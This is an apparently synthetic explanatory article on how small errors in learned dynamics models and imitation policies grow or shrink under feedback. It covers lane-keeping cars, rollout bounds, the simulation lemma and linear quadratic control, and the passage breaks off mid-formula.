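# How small errors in a learned model grow under feedback

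## How a small error in a model can grow

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly measures a system and acts on it to keep it in a desired state. Examples include thermostats, cruise controls and the software that steers a car. Each action affects the next measurements, which in turn shape the next action, and engineers call this feedback. A controller usually needs a model of the system. Engineers can derive that model from physics or fit it to recorded data, but a model fitted to data is nearly always slightly wrong.

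In a one-off task, such as labelling photographs, a small mistake stays small because the next photograph does not depend on the last label. Under feedback, a mistake changes the model's action, which changes the situation the model must handle next. When a model steers a car, for example, this loop sometimes corrects the mistake within a second or two and sometimes enlarges it until the car leaves the road.

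### A car that has to stay in its lane

The state of a car on a marked road is the set of numbers that describes its situation at one moment. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses four: the car's sideways distance from its path, the angle between its heading and the path, and the rate at which each of these changes. The action is the steering angle. A policy, also called a controller in control theory, is a rule for choosing an action from sensor readings. Engineers often learn a policy by behaviour cloning, which means recording an expert, here a human driver, and fitting a function that predicts the expert's actions.

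A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and the action. It can be a few equations about tyres and rotation, or a large neural network. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan et al., 2025) uses both kinds. Its vehicle model turns steering commands into positions, accounting for wind and the delay before the wheels respond. Its "world model" generates the next camera image from earlier images and positions.

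The one-step error is the error of a single prediction made from a true state. A rollout is a multi-step prediction made by repeatedly feeding the model's output back in as its next input. The horizon, written H, is the number of steps over which one predicts or judges behaviour. At 20 steps a second, five seconds of driving is a horizon of 100.

A prediction error that is small after one step can become large over a rollout. At 20 metres a second, a car pointing one degree away from its lane drifts sideways by about 35 centimetres every second. If a model gets the heading wrong by one degree, its predicted position is off by less than 2 centimetres after one step. After five seconds of rollout with nothing to correct it, the prediction is off by about 1.75 metres, roughly half the width of a lane. Goff and colleagues tested their world model once with every generated image replaced by the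 real one before the next was generated, and once with the generated images left in place. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of quadrotor control, makes the same comparison to measure how fast a model's errors build up.

A model acts in open loop when it acts without looking at new observations, like a driver steering for three seconds with closed eyes, and in closed loop when it acts on each new observation. The terms also describe two ways of testing a driving model. An open-loop test gives the model recorded scenes and compares its plans with what the human driver did, whereas a closed-loop test lets the model drive. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that in real driving, every scene follows from what the driver did before, including any errors. An open-loop test therefore cannot measure accumulating errors or the ability to recover from them, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*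 (2026) explains.

Models are wrong for two reasons. Estimation error comes from limited data and shrinks as the data grow. Misspecification remains even with unlimited data, because no model in the chosen class is correct. Vu and colleagues, for instance, treat the sideways force of a tyre as proportional to its slip angle, the angle between where the tyre points and where it travels. This approximation is good while the angle is small but fails in a skid. Recordings of a thousand skids would not fix it, because they would only help determine the best straight line through a curve.

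The error from misspecification can grow with the horizon even without feedback. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, study models that generate a sequence one symbol at a time and use the same parameters at every position. In their simplest example, almost all sequences are coin flips, but a rare few are all ones. Standard training picks the parameters that make the data most probable. The penalty for fitting the rare sequences badly adds up over their length, so training improves the fit to them by worsening the fit to the common ones. Even with infinite data, the trained model is far worse than the best model in the class, by a factor that rises with the length of the sequence.

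### Four routes from a small error to a large effect

The most familiar way for a small error to grow is through rollouts, in which a model's predictions become inputs to its later predictions. Suppose a model places a car slightly too far to the left. The next prediction starts from that false position and adds its own error, and both carry over into the prediction after that. This can happen even if the real car never moves. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists small inaccuracies in geometry, velocity and the timing of contact between objects among the errors that accumulate this way, until the predicted path is one that no physical object could follow.

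Errors can also grow without a rollout, because real actions move the real system to states where the model is worse. Human drivers rarely leave the middle of the lane, so their recordings contain few examples of how to steer from its edge. A cloned policy makes a small steering error and drifts towards the edge, where it has little training data and its next error is likely to be larger. Textbooks such as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) call this covariate shift. The important factor is coverage, which is how well the training data represent the states and actions that the policy will meet. In *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026), a "student" policy learned robot air hockey by imitating a "teacher" policy. At the 95th percentile of distance, the student's own trajectories lay 16.8 times farther from the training data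 than fresh trajectories of the teacher did. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a driving model's plan strayed more than a set distance from the human path inside a junction. It strayed on 2–3% of frames when the model planned from the human driver's positions, and on 12% when it planned from positions it had reached by its own driving.

Small errors can also grow when a planner searches for good actions. The planner tries many steering sequences inside the model and keeps the one with the highest predicted value. Some candidates score well only because the model is wrong about them, and the search tends to find exactly those. If the model overstates the grip of the tyres in fast bends, the winning plan will take a bend fast. This is called model exploitation. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one-step predictions can look accurate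 on average while rollouts distort the estimated values enough for a policy to exploit the errors. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), models trained on random actions gave stable rollouts under random actions, but their errors exploded under better-chosen ones, at least when the networks lacked a component that keeps their internal signals in range. Part of the reason is that competent actions lead to states that random ones never reach, so the training data does not cover them. An optimiser searches for competent actions, so it will tend to run into the same gap.

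Finally, the policy's behaviour produces its next training data. If a policy keeps close to the left-hand line, its logs show it driving there, and engineers who retrain it on those logs as examples of good driving reinforce the habit. Retraining can instead correct the habit when the right actions come from another source. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes one such method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), in which engineers run the policy, ask an expert for the right action in each state it reached, add the answers to the training set and train again. The air-hockey student saved 67.1% of shots when it had learned only from the teacher's trajectories, and 98.7% after one round of correction on its own states. Gao and colleagues point out that data a policy collects by itself contain a given mistake only as often as the policy makes it, so a policy that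 seldom drifts records few recoveries.

### When feedback shrinks an error

Feedback is also the standard way to correct errors. When a gust pushes the car to the right, the camera registers the shift and the controller steers left, without any model of the wind. A well-designed cruise control reaches its set speed whether the car weighs one tonne or three, so a large error in the assumed weight hardly matters. *Feedback Fundamentals* (2020), a set of lecture slides, lists among the good properties of feedback that it weakens disturbances and makes good systems from bad components. The only bad properties it lists are that feedback may cause instability and that it feeds measurement noise into the system. A system is stable if the effect of a disturbance fades with time. It therefore matters whether a particular loop damps an error or amplifies it.

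Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, found that the error in a learned model's multi-step forecasts soon levelled off when the simulated system was stable, contrary to the common view that errors multiply at every step. The error became much worse as the system approached instability.

Cloned driving policies sometimes correct their drift and sometimes drift further. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes one that left its lane in a simulator, steered back and continued along its route, where the textbook account predicts further drift. The paper reports this only as an observation, but it proposes a way to measure recovery. The tester starts the car up to 3 metres off centre and up to 30 degrees off course, and counts a recovery if within five seconds it comes close to the right line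 and stays there for a second. Gao and colleagues saw both outcomes in the same models. A drifting car usually steered back on straight road but often did not in junctions. Failed and successful attempts at the same turn looked nearly alike before the junction entry, but 5 metres past it the failed attempt had the larger heading error in 82% of the pairs.

Observing more often does not guarantee that errors will shrink. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested imitation policies on simulated robot tasks and rarely found that acting on each new observation made deviations fade. In some cases the robot would have done better to carry out a short plan without looking. According to the paper, this is probably because the policies had learned only from demonstrations and had little practice in recovering from deviations.

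### A wrong forecast, a lost reward and a changed behaviour

A "large effect" can mean three things. Forecast error is the gap between what the model predicts and what happens. Lost reward is how much worse the outcome is on the task's score, such as time spent safely in the lane. Changed behaviour is the difference between what the system does and what it would have done with a correct model, or what the expert would have done.

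A world model that draws the roadside trees wrongly has a large forecast error, but the car may still drive perfectly. When two ways around a parked van are equally good, a tiny change in the model can flip the choice from left to right, which changes the behaviour a great deal and the reward hardly at all. A car that runs 20 centimetres wide loses almost no reward on an open road, but perhaps all of it beside a wall. Vu and colleagues make this last point about steering commands, where two equal departures from the expert can have very different consequences, especially near sharp bends or at the limits of what the car can do.

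Goff and colleagues compared a policy trained only on recordings with two trained in simulators built from driving data. The recording-trained policy had the lowest trajectory error on held-out recordings, 0.361, compared with 0.369 and 0.394 for the other two. But when the policies drove, it settled into a good lane position in only 5 of 24 tests, while the other two did so in all 24.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published driving systems in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* Among seven of them, the system with the smallest trajectory error had the second-lowest closed-loop driving score, and the overall correlation between error and score was weak (−0.36, where −1 would mean that smaller errors always went with better driving). A different open-loop score, which checks a plan for collisions, leaving the road and progress, had a much stronger correlation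 with closed-loop driving (0.90 across eight systems). These samples are small, but the size of a forecast error seems to matter less than whether it concerns something the task depends on. Measures of distance from the expert also often penalise valid alternatives, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes.

### What theorems, experiments and field records can establish

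*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves an upper bound on rollout error for every system that meets its assumptions. The one-step error must stay below a fixed size wherever the rollouts go, and one step of the real dynamics can multiply the gap between two states by no more than a fixed factor. The real and predicted runs must also start in the same state and follow the same list of actions. The actual error may be far below the bound. The first assumption is hard to check, because it must hold even in states that the rollouts reach only after they have gone astray. Because the actions are fixed in advance, the result does not cover a controller that reacts to what it observes.

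In a controlled experiment, Gao and colleagues tested three driving models on turns they normally passed, but rotated the car by four degrees at the entry to the junction. The models then failed 3 of 17, 5 of 27 and 14 of 44 turns, whereas shifting the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused 1 failure in 176 runs. Because the experiment held everything else equal, the heading error must have caused the failures. It is unclear how far this finding generalises. The harmful direction of rotation differed between the models, so the experiment does not reveal a single mechanism, and it took place in simulators.

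Field records cover varied real-world driving but lack experimental controls. Goff and colleagues report about two months of driving by 500 users of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, with the two policies trained in simulators. Over more than 87,000 trips, the system was active for 28% of the time with one policy and 30% with the other. Policies trained this way therefore work well enough on real roads for people to use them. The figures don't show why drivers switched the system off for the rest of the time. When a driver takes over during a drift, it is also impossible to see whether the drift would have grown. The field data don't include the policy that failed in the simulator, so they can't be used to check whether its errors would have grown on the road too.

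## Theory: bounds on prediction and value error

The upper bound on rollout error from the previous section takes only a few lines to prove, and the proof shows when errors die out, add up or multiply.

### How far a rollout can drift

Suppose a model and the real system start in the same state and receive the same sequence of actions. Let ε be the model's largest one-step error over all states and actions. Let L, the Lipschitz constant, be the largest factor by which one step of the real dynamics can stretch the distance between two states. Let e(h) be the distance between the predicted and real states after h steps.

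After one step the gap is at most ε, because both runs began in the same place. At every later step the model starts from its own predicted state, which is already off by e(h−1). Now imagine putting the real system into that predicted state for a single step. It would land within ε of the model's next prediction, since the two differ only by a one-step error. It would also land within L·e(h−1) of the place where the real system actually goes, since one step stretches the existing gap by at most L. The new gap cannot be larger than these two distances together:

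e(h) ≤ ε + L·e(h−1)

Applying this again and again gives e(2) ≤ ε(1 + L), then e(3) ≤ ε(1 + L + L²), and after H steps

e(H) ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

Every term in the sum is the mistake of one step. The most recent mistake enters at its original size, while the dynamics have had H−1 steps in which to stretch the oldest one. For a one-step error of 0.01, the bound comes to:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
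|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1,378 |

When L is below 1, old errors shrink about as fast as the model adds new ones, and the total error never exceeds ε/(1−L). Errors accumulate linearly when L equals 1 and exponentially when L is above 1, so in the latter case a model that looks accurate over ten steps may be useless over fifty.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove this bound for systems that involve chance. They measure the gap between two probability distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance one would have to move the probability to turn one distribution into the other. They also show that L can be the smaller of the real system's constant and the model's, because the proof also works if one applies the model to the real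 state.

This suggests making the learned model smoother, although a model much smoother than reality must have a larger one-step error somewhere. Asadi and colleagues tested smoother models on two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. They capped the size of the weights in their neural network models, trained policies inside those models and then ran the policies on the actual tasks. Policies trained with an intermediate cap performed best on both tasks.

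### Why the bound is often far too pessimistic

The bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because some systems reach it. Asadi and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its state by L at every step, and a model that does the same but always adds ε. The errors all point in the same direction, so the gap between the model and the system equals the bound exactly.

Most models do not err this consistently. If L = 1 and the one-step errors are independent and equally likely to point either way, they partly cancel. The typical gap after 50 steps is then about 0.01 × √50, or 0.07, rather than 0.5.

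The bound also uses the model's worst-case error for ε. If a car model is accurate to a millimetre on dry roads but off by half a metre in a skid, ε is half a metre, even if the car never skids.

L is also a worst case, and it can enormously exaggerate how much errors grow. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) uses the example of an object with a position and a velocity, which a controller accelerates. With steps of a tenth of a second, positions in metres and velocities in metres per second, one step can stretch the gap between two states by at most about 5%, which compounds to a factor of about 70 billion over 500 steps. But the true factor is at most about 50, because an error in velocity adds a little to the position error at every step instead of multiplying it. The car with the wrong heading in the opening example drifts in the same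 way.

Fan and Ramadge extend the stretch factor to cover a policy that reacts to the current state. They take the next state's sensitivity to the current state and add the next state's sensitivity to the action multiplied by the policy's sensitivity to the state. Because this sum uses only the sizes of the sensitivities, it doesn't account for whether the policy's reaction narrows or widens the gap between two runs. Suppose the next state is the current state plus the action, and the policy always chooses minus half the current state. Any gap between two runs then halves at every step, but the sum is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the bound grows exponentially.

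### From prediction error to lost reward

When the score is a total over many steps, an early mistake does more harm than a late one because it can affect every later reward. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) bounds the error in a policy's predicted total reward over H steps by a weighted sum of one-step errors, with weight H−h on the error at step h. Over 50 steps, the first error has weight 49 and the second-to-last has weight 1. These weights match the case L = 1 above, and a larger L would give early errors even more weight.

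The paper's remedy is to train H separate models, each of which predicts the state h steps after the starting state directly, given the actions in between. No model takes another's prediction as input, so the weights H−h disappear from the bound. However, the analysis assumes the same training error at every h, while predicting fifty steps ahead in a single prediction may be much harder than predicting one. In tests on three simulated tasks with horizons of up to eight steps, the multi-step model did at least as well as the ordinary one.

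Much of the theory uses a different set-up that does not require a distance between states. The model gives a probability for each possible next state, and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t as much as one now. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1−γ) = 100. The quantity 1/(1−γ) also serves as the horizon. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) makes this precise by showing that rewards later than a modest multiple of 1/(1−γ) steps hardly affect the value.

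The central result here is the simulation lemma, which goes back to the same paper by Kearns and Singh. It bounds how wrong the value of a policy can be when one computes it in a model instead of the real environment. The original version limited the error in each transition probability separately. Later versions limit the total variation distance between the real and the predicted distribution of the next state. Call that limit δ, and let r be the largest error in the predicted reward. Then for every policy and starting state,

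value error ≤ r/(1−γ) + γδ/(1−γ)²

The proof uses the fact that the value of a state is its reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Let D be the largest value error at any state. The model's value at a state can be wrong for three reasons. The immediate reward may be off by up to r. The model may put up to a share δ of the probability on the wrong states, and since values range from 0 to 1/(1−γ), this adds at most γδ/(1−γ) to the error. Where the model gets the next state right, its value for that state may still be off by up to D, which adds at most γD. So D ≤ r + γδ/(1−γ) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma.

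The horizon appears squared because a mistake can happen at any of about 1/(1−γ) steps and can then reduce the total reward by up to 1/(1−γ). The stretch factor L does not appear because the proof already assumes that landing in a wrong state could lose all the remaining reward.

### The tight version

The lemma can give very large bounds. If γ = 0.99, the model has no reward error, and its next-state probabilities differ from the true ones by a total of 0.02 (the L1 distance) at every step, then δ = 0.01 and the bound on the value error is 0.99 × 0.01/0.01² = 99. Since values lie between 0 and 100, a 1% error per step seems to make the model's estimate nearly meaningless.

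Lobel and Parr's *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* shows why the lemma's proof gives a looser bound than necessary. If the model can misplace 1% of the probability at each step, the proof adds another 1% every time without accounting for how much is already misplaced. After 100 steps the total reaches 100%, and it keeps growing even though no more probability can be misplaced.

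They instead track the overlap of the two distributions, which is the sum over all states of the smaller of the two probabilities. If the total variation distance is δ, the overlap is 1−δ. At the next step, the real system and the model each move this shared probability according to their own transition probabilities, which overlap by at least 1−δ from every state. The overlap after t steps is therefore at least (1−δ)^t. In the example, it is still 0.99^100, or 37%, after 100 steps.

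The shared part earns the same reward in both worlds, apart from any error r. The rest earns at most 1 per step in one world and at least 0 in the other. Adding this up over time gives

value error ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−r)/(1−γ(1−δ))

With the same numbers, this is 100 − 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 49.75, about half the old figure.

Lobel and Parr use an environment with two states to show that no better bound is possible from γ, r and δ alone. One state gives a reward of 1 per step, the other gives 0, and the system always stays in the state where it starts. The model is the same except that, at each step, the system moves from the rewarding state to the other with probability δ. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the real value of starting in the rewarding state is 100. In the model, the 1% chance of leaving at each step acts like a second discount, so the combined factor is 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 and the value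 is 50.25. The error is 49.75, which equals the bound.

The improvement matters most when δ is at least 1−γ. At δ = 0.0001, the old bound is 0.99 and the new one is 0.98. The improvement also matters less over a short, fixed horizon. For 50 undiscounted steps with δ = 0.01, the old bound on the error is 12.25 out of a possible 50, and the new one is 10.5. The tight bound still describes a worst case, in which every slip leads to a state with no reward and no way back. In an environment where a controller can recover, the same δ may cause very little error in value.

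### Acting on the model's best policy

So far the policy has been the same in the model and in reality. A planner instead picks the policy with the highest value in the model. Suppose the model estimates the value of every policy to within E. Its estimate for the truly best policy is then at most E below that policy's true value, and its estimate for the planner's policy is at least as high. The true value of the planner's policy is at most E below its estimate. The planner's policy is therefore at most 2E worse than the best one in reality.

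The argument works only if E holds for both of these policies, including one that nobody was considering when they fitted the model. It doesn't cover a model that is accurate for most policies but greatly overestimates the value of a few, and model exploitation selects those few.

The bound of 2E is also only an upper limit, and planning can succeed with a model that is poor in many respects. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* writes the simulation lemma as an exact equation, a form that Jamieson, in *Lecture 2b*, of a course at the University of Washington, also teaches:

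Q − Q̂ = γ(I − γP̂)⁻¹(P − P̂)V

Here Q and Q̂ are the real and predicted values of taking each action in each state and following the policy afterwards, and V is the policy's real value in each state. P and P̂ are tables of the real and predicted transition probabilities (inside the inverse, P̂ also includes the policy's choice of actions), and I is the identity matrix. The term (P − P̂)V is the error in the average value of the next state, and the inverse matrix adds up that error over the discounted future. Confusing two states of equal value adds no error to this term, even if the states look very different.

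A learner can need far less data to find a nearly optimal policy than to estimate the whole table P accurately. In an environment with 1,000 states and 10 actions, P has 10 million entries. If the learner can sample the outcome of any action in any state, the number of samples it needs for an accurate table grows with the square of the number of states. *Reinforcement Learning* proves that the number needed for a nearly optimal policy grows only in proportion to the number of states, apart from a logarithmic factor. The learner only has to estimate one average value for each state and action, which takes far fewer samples than estimating 1,000 separate probabilities. The proof assumes that the table can represent the true environment and that the learner can sample everywhere, so it doesn't cover misspecification or gaps in the data.

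### Why practice looks worse than the theory

Practitioners say that errors compound badly in learned models, much worse than in model-free methods, which learn values or policies directly. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, finds this puzzling because the simulation lemma implies that value error, as a share of the maximum value, grows only in proportion to the horizon. (The absolute error grows with the square of the horizon, as above, because the maximum value is itself proportional to the horizon.) Almost no method that learns from single transitions can do better in general, and many popular model-free methods have worse guarantees for finding a good policy.

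Jiang answers that the trouble probably lies in the one-step error rather than in how errors accumulate. The lemma requires a small total variation error. In theory, one gets this by fitting a probabilistic model with the parameters that make the recorded next states most probable. This training reduces the KL divergence, and by Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A KL divergence of 0.0002, for example, guarantees δ ≤ 0.01.

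Practitioners in deep reinforcement learning usually train a network to output a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the recorded one. Fan and Ramadge point out that the total variation distance between two deterministic models is 1 whenever they give different next states, however small the difference. A model that puts a car one millimetre from its true position has the same total variation error as one that puts it in another city. The simulation lemma then gives no useful bound on value error, however close the model's predictions are to the true states.

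Minimising squared distance can also produce predictions of states that never occur. When the next state is random, the single prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, which may itself be impossible. If half of all drivers pass a parked van on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into the van. Asadi and colleagues found this problem in a grid world with two ghosts that wander at random. A model that predicted the average next state showed the ghosts standing still, because their possible moves cancel, so it was little use for planning a way around them. Jiang cites similar evidence from Talvitie, whose models of screen images produced pictures that the real system could never show. A model with a small total variation error would rarely do this, because it would put nearly all of its probability on states that can happen.

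### When small distances are enough

Models trained on squared distance do often work, and Jiang's explanation is smoothness. Suppose that states a distance x apart never differ in value by more than K·x. A prediction that misses by a small distance then lands in a state of nearly the right value. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Framework for Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*, prove that for deterministic systems and models,

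value error ≤ γ/(1−γ) × K × average prediction distance

where the average runs over the states and actions that the policy meets in reality. With γ = 0.99 and an average miss of 0.01, the error is at most 0.99K. If K = 1, that is about 1 point out of a possible 100. If K = 100, it is 99.

The stretch factor L helps to determine K. Suppose the reward changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. A small displacement then changes the reward by at most its own size at the first step, γL times its size at the second, (γL)² times at the third, and so on. When γL is below 1, these changes add up to at most 1/(1−γL) per unit of displacement, so K is at most 9.2 at L = 0.9 and 100 at L = 1. At L = 1.1 the sum grows without limit. The inequality above therefore bounds the value error by 9.1 at L = 0.9 and 99 at L = 1, but gives no guarantee at L = 1.1. Asadi and colleagues derive the same formula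 directly from their rollout bound.

Luo and colleagues call the smoothness assumption strong, and Fan and Ramadge doubt that it usually holds. A small nudge to a walking robot's leg may make the robot fall and lose all its later reward, so two nearly identical states can have very different values. Even where K is finite, it can be as large as the horizon, and the bound then grows with the square of the horizon.

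The proof needs the value function to be smooth only in the learned model, so an engineer can inspect the model and penalise sharp changes in value during training. Luo and colleagues' bound also contains the plain distance rather than its square, and training on plain distance gave significantly better results in their experiments. Linear-quadratic control, a standard problem in control theory, needs neither change, because its value functions are smooth and, with Gaussian noise, minimising squared distance is the same as maximising the probability of the data.

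Fan and Ramadge also derive a one-sided bound for dynamics that stretch gaps only slightly, without assuming that values are smooth. The real reward of the policy that collected the data cannot be much higher than the model's estimate, but it can be much lower. A planner that exploits its model needs protection against such overestimates.

### Errors where the policy goes

All the averages above are over the states that the policy under study visits, whereas training makes the error small on the states in the data. The two errors are linked by coverage, which can be measured by C, the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the policy meets a state and action to how often they occur together in the data. The average error under the policy is at most C times the average error on the data. If a racing policy spends 20% of its time in fast bends that make up 1% of the recordings,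 C is at least 20, and an average error of 0.01 on the recordings could mean an average of 0.2 under the policy. If the recordings contain no fast bends, C is infinite, and a small error on the recordings does not guarantee a small error under the policy.

The worst-case bounds assume a small error at every state, which hides the need for the training data to cover the states the policy visits. This coverage is hard to ensure in planning, because the data must cover a policy that the planner has not yet produced. One common approach is to keep each new policy close to the one that collected the data. Luo and colleagues prove a bound for this case, but it includes a penalty that grows with the distance between the two policies and with the square of the horizon, so the policies must be very close over long horizons. Another approach is to keep the model's rollouts short and start each one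 from a recorded state, as MBPO does.

Jiang notes that one can also apply the simulation lemma with the error averaged over the states that the policy visits in the model, instead of those it visits in the real environment. Coverage then means that the states visited in the model resemble the data. This is easier to check than coverage in the real environment, because the engineer can run the model as often as needed.

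### Models that predict only rewards

If most details of the next state don't matter, one option is to use a model that doesn't predict them. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, plans with such a model. Jiang analyses a simplified version of its training loss. The model starts from a recorded state, steps through the recorded actions, and predicts the reward at each step. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted and recorded rewards, regardless of whether the model's intermediate states are right.

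In a random environment, a false model can have a lower value of this loss than the true one. Suppose a game has two moves, and the first leads to room A or room C with equal probability, whatever the player does. In room A, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. In room C, the rewards are swapped. A player who looks at the room before choosing always gets 1. In the false model, the first move always leads to a room B, where both directions give ½. The recordings come from a player who chose at random. The true model draws a room by chance, so it predicts the wrong reward half of the time, and its average loss is ½. The false model always predicts ½ and is always off by ½, so its average loss is ¼. More data makes selecting the false model more certain. Yet under that model the perfect policy has a value of ½ instead of 1.

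The loss fails because it replays the recorded actions in open loop. Looking at the room helps only a player who can respond to what they see, which is impossible when the actions are fixed in advance. Averaging the true model's predictions before scoring them would not solve the problem either, because both models would then predict ½ and have the same loss.

Jiang has a second counterexample for deterministic environments, such as chess and Go. In a game of H moves, the reward depends only on the last move, with 1 for left and 0 for right. A false model predicts the correct reward for every sequence of moves except going right every time, for which it predicts 100. In recordings of random play, that sequence appears with probability 1 in 2^H, which for 50 moves is about one in a million billion, so no realistic amount of data would reveal the error through rewards alone. A planner that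 used the false model would go right every time and get a reward of 0.

Coverage as defined above does not prevent this. Random play takes each action half the time, so C is only 2 for any policy. But the reward-prediction loss requires coverage of whole action sequences, and the corresponding ratio doubles with every move. Training a model to predict the next state avoids this problem here. The false model's state includes a record of all past moves, unlike the real game's, so its predicted states are wrong as soon as the player goes right.

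The failure depends on the data being fixed. A learner that could try the plan it rates highest would go right every time, earn 0 instead of 100, and discover the mistake in one game.

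## Theory: linear systems under feedback control

Bounds based on a stretch factor treat a policy's reaction as another source of error growth, even when the reaction reduces the error. But in a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus noise, so one can calculate exactly how much of an error remains after each pass around the feedback loop.

### One state and one action

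Suppose the state is a single number x, the deviation of some quantity from its target, and the next state is

x′ = ax + bu

where u is the action. With a = 20 and no action, a deviation becomes twenty times as large at every step. Engineers know a exactly and estimate that b = 1. According to this model, the action u = −ax brings x to zero in one step. In the real system it gives

x′ = ax − bax = a(1 − b)x

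If b really is 1, the deviation disappears at once. Otherwise the loop multiplies it by a(1 − b) at every step, so it fades only if the error in b is below 1/a. For a = 20, that limit is 5%. If b is 1.049, the factor is −0.98, and 500 steps shrink a deviation to about 0.00004 of its original size. If b is 1.051, the factor is −1.02, and the deviation grows about 20,000-fold over the same 500 steps. The two systems behave almost identically over a single step, and it would take a lot of noisy data to tell them apart.

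The same error in b would be harmless if the controller did nothing, because b affects the state only through the action. To cancel a twentyfold growth, the controller has to subtract 20x from 20x, and a 5% error in one of these terms leaves a remainder as large as x. When a = 0.5, there is little to cancel and the tolerance is 200%. The loop would stay stable even if the action had no effect.

A gentler controller doesn't help much. With u = −kx, each step multiplies the deviation by a − bk, so the loop is stable for any b between (a−1)/k and (a+1)/k. Changing k moves this range up or down, but the upper end is always (a+1)/(a−1) times the lower end. That ratio is 1.1 for a = 20 and 21 for a = 1.1. Acting more often helps because the deviation has less time to grow between corrections. If the controller acts twice per original step, a falls from 20 to √20, or about 4.5, and the tolerated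 error in b rises from 5% to 22%. With four actions per original step, it rises to 47%.

### The cost of treating an estimate as the truth

Real systems have several state variables and often several actions. The standard problem is the linear quadratic regulator, or LQR:

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

Here x and u are lists of numbers, A and B are matrices, and w is random noise. The aim is to minimise the long-run average of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared actions. If A and B are known, the best controller is u = Kx, where the fixed matrix K comes from solving the Riccati equation.

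With this controller, the loop multiplies the state by A + BK at every step. The loop is stable exactly when the spectral radius of this matrix, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below 1. The spectral radius gives the long-run rate of growth or decay, so a loop can be stable even when L, the largest stretch in a single step, is above 1.

When A and B are unknown, the simplest approach is certainty equivalence: estimate both matrices from data and compute K as if the estimates were exactly right. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, prove that if both estimates are within ε of the truth, and ε is small enough,

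excess cost ≤ C × ε²

where the excess is measured against the best possible controller and C depends on the system. Halving the error therefore cuts the bound on the excess cost to a quarter.

The excess cost grows with the square of ε because the best K minimizes the cost, so the slope of the cost there is zero. A small ε shifts the computed K by an amount proportional to ε, and a small shift away from the minimum raises the cost in proportion to the square of the shift. The proof uses an exact formula in which the excess cost is the weighted squared error in K multiplied by the variance of the state under the controller in use. That variance grows without limit as the loop approaches instability, so the square law can't hold for large errors.

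The one-number system shows both effects. Suppose actions cost nothing and the noise has variance 1. The best controller cancels the whole deviation at every step, so only the latest noise remains and the average cost is 1. If the estimate of b is off by δ, each noise term lingers and shrinks by a factor aδ per step. The average cost is then 1 + (aδ)² + (aδ)⁴ + …, which equals 1/(1 − (aδ)²). For a = 20:

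| Error in b | Excess cost |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% |
| 1% | 4% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 4% | 178% |
| 4.9% | 2,425% |
| 5% or more | infinite |

Up to about 1%, doubling the error quadruples the excess cost. Near 5%, a tiny further increase in the error raises the excess cost enormously. In *Influence Functions for Data Attribution in System Identification and LQR Control*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate how a controller's predicted cost would change if one recorded run were missing from its training data. They run into the same difficulty, because their linear approximation can fail when the loop's spectral radius is close to 1.

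No single threshold for ε is small enough for every system. Mania and colleagues give the example of a system with a = 1 and a tiny positive b that is estimated as zero. The estimation error can be arbitrarily small, but no controller can affect the state in the estimated model, so the Riccati equation has no solution.

Their theorem is also much stricter than necessary. For the system with a = 20, it requires an error below about 0.00000008, although the loop is stable for errors up to 0.05. Mania and colleagues say they preferred a short formula to a tight one. The theorem is therefore good evidence for how the cost scales once the error is very small, but an engineer can't use it to tell whether a particular model is accurate enough.

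### Designing for a range of systems

The alternative is to design a controller that works for every system the data have not ruled out. Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017), in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, do this in three steps. They fit A and B by least squares, estimate how far each could be from the truth, and then choose the controller with the lowest upper bound on its cost over all systems within those limits. They prove that

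relative excess cost ≤ 5 × (ε_A + ε_B‖K‖) × S

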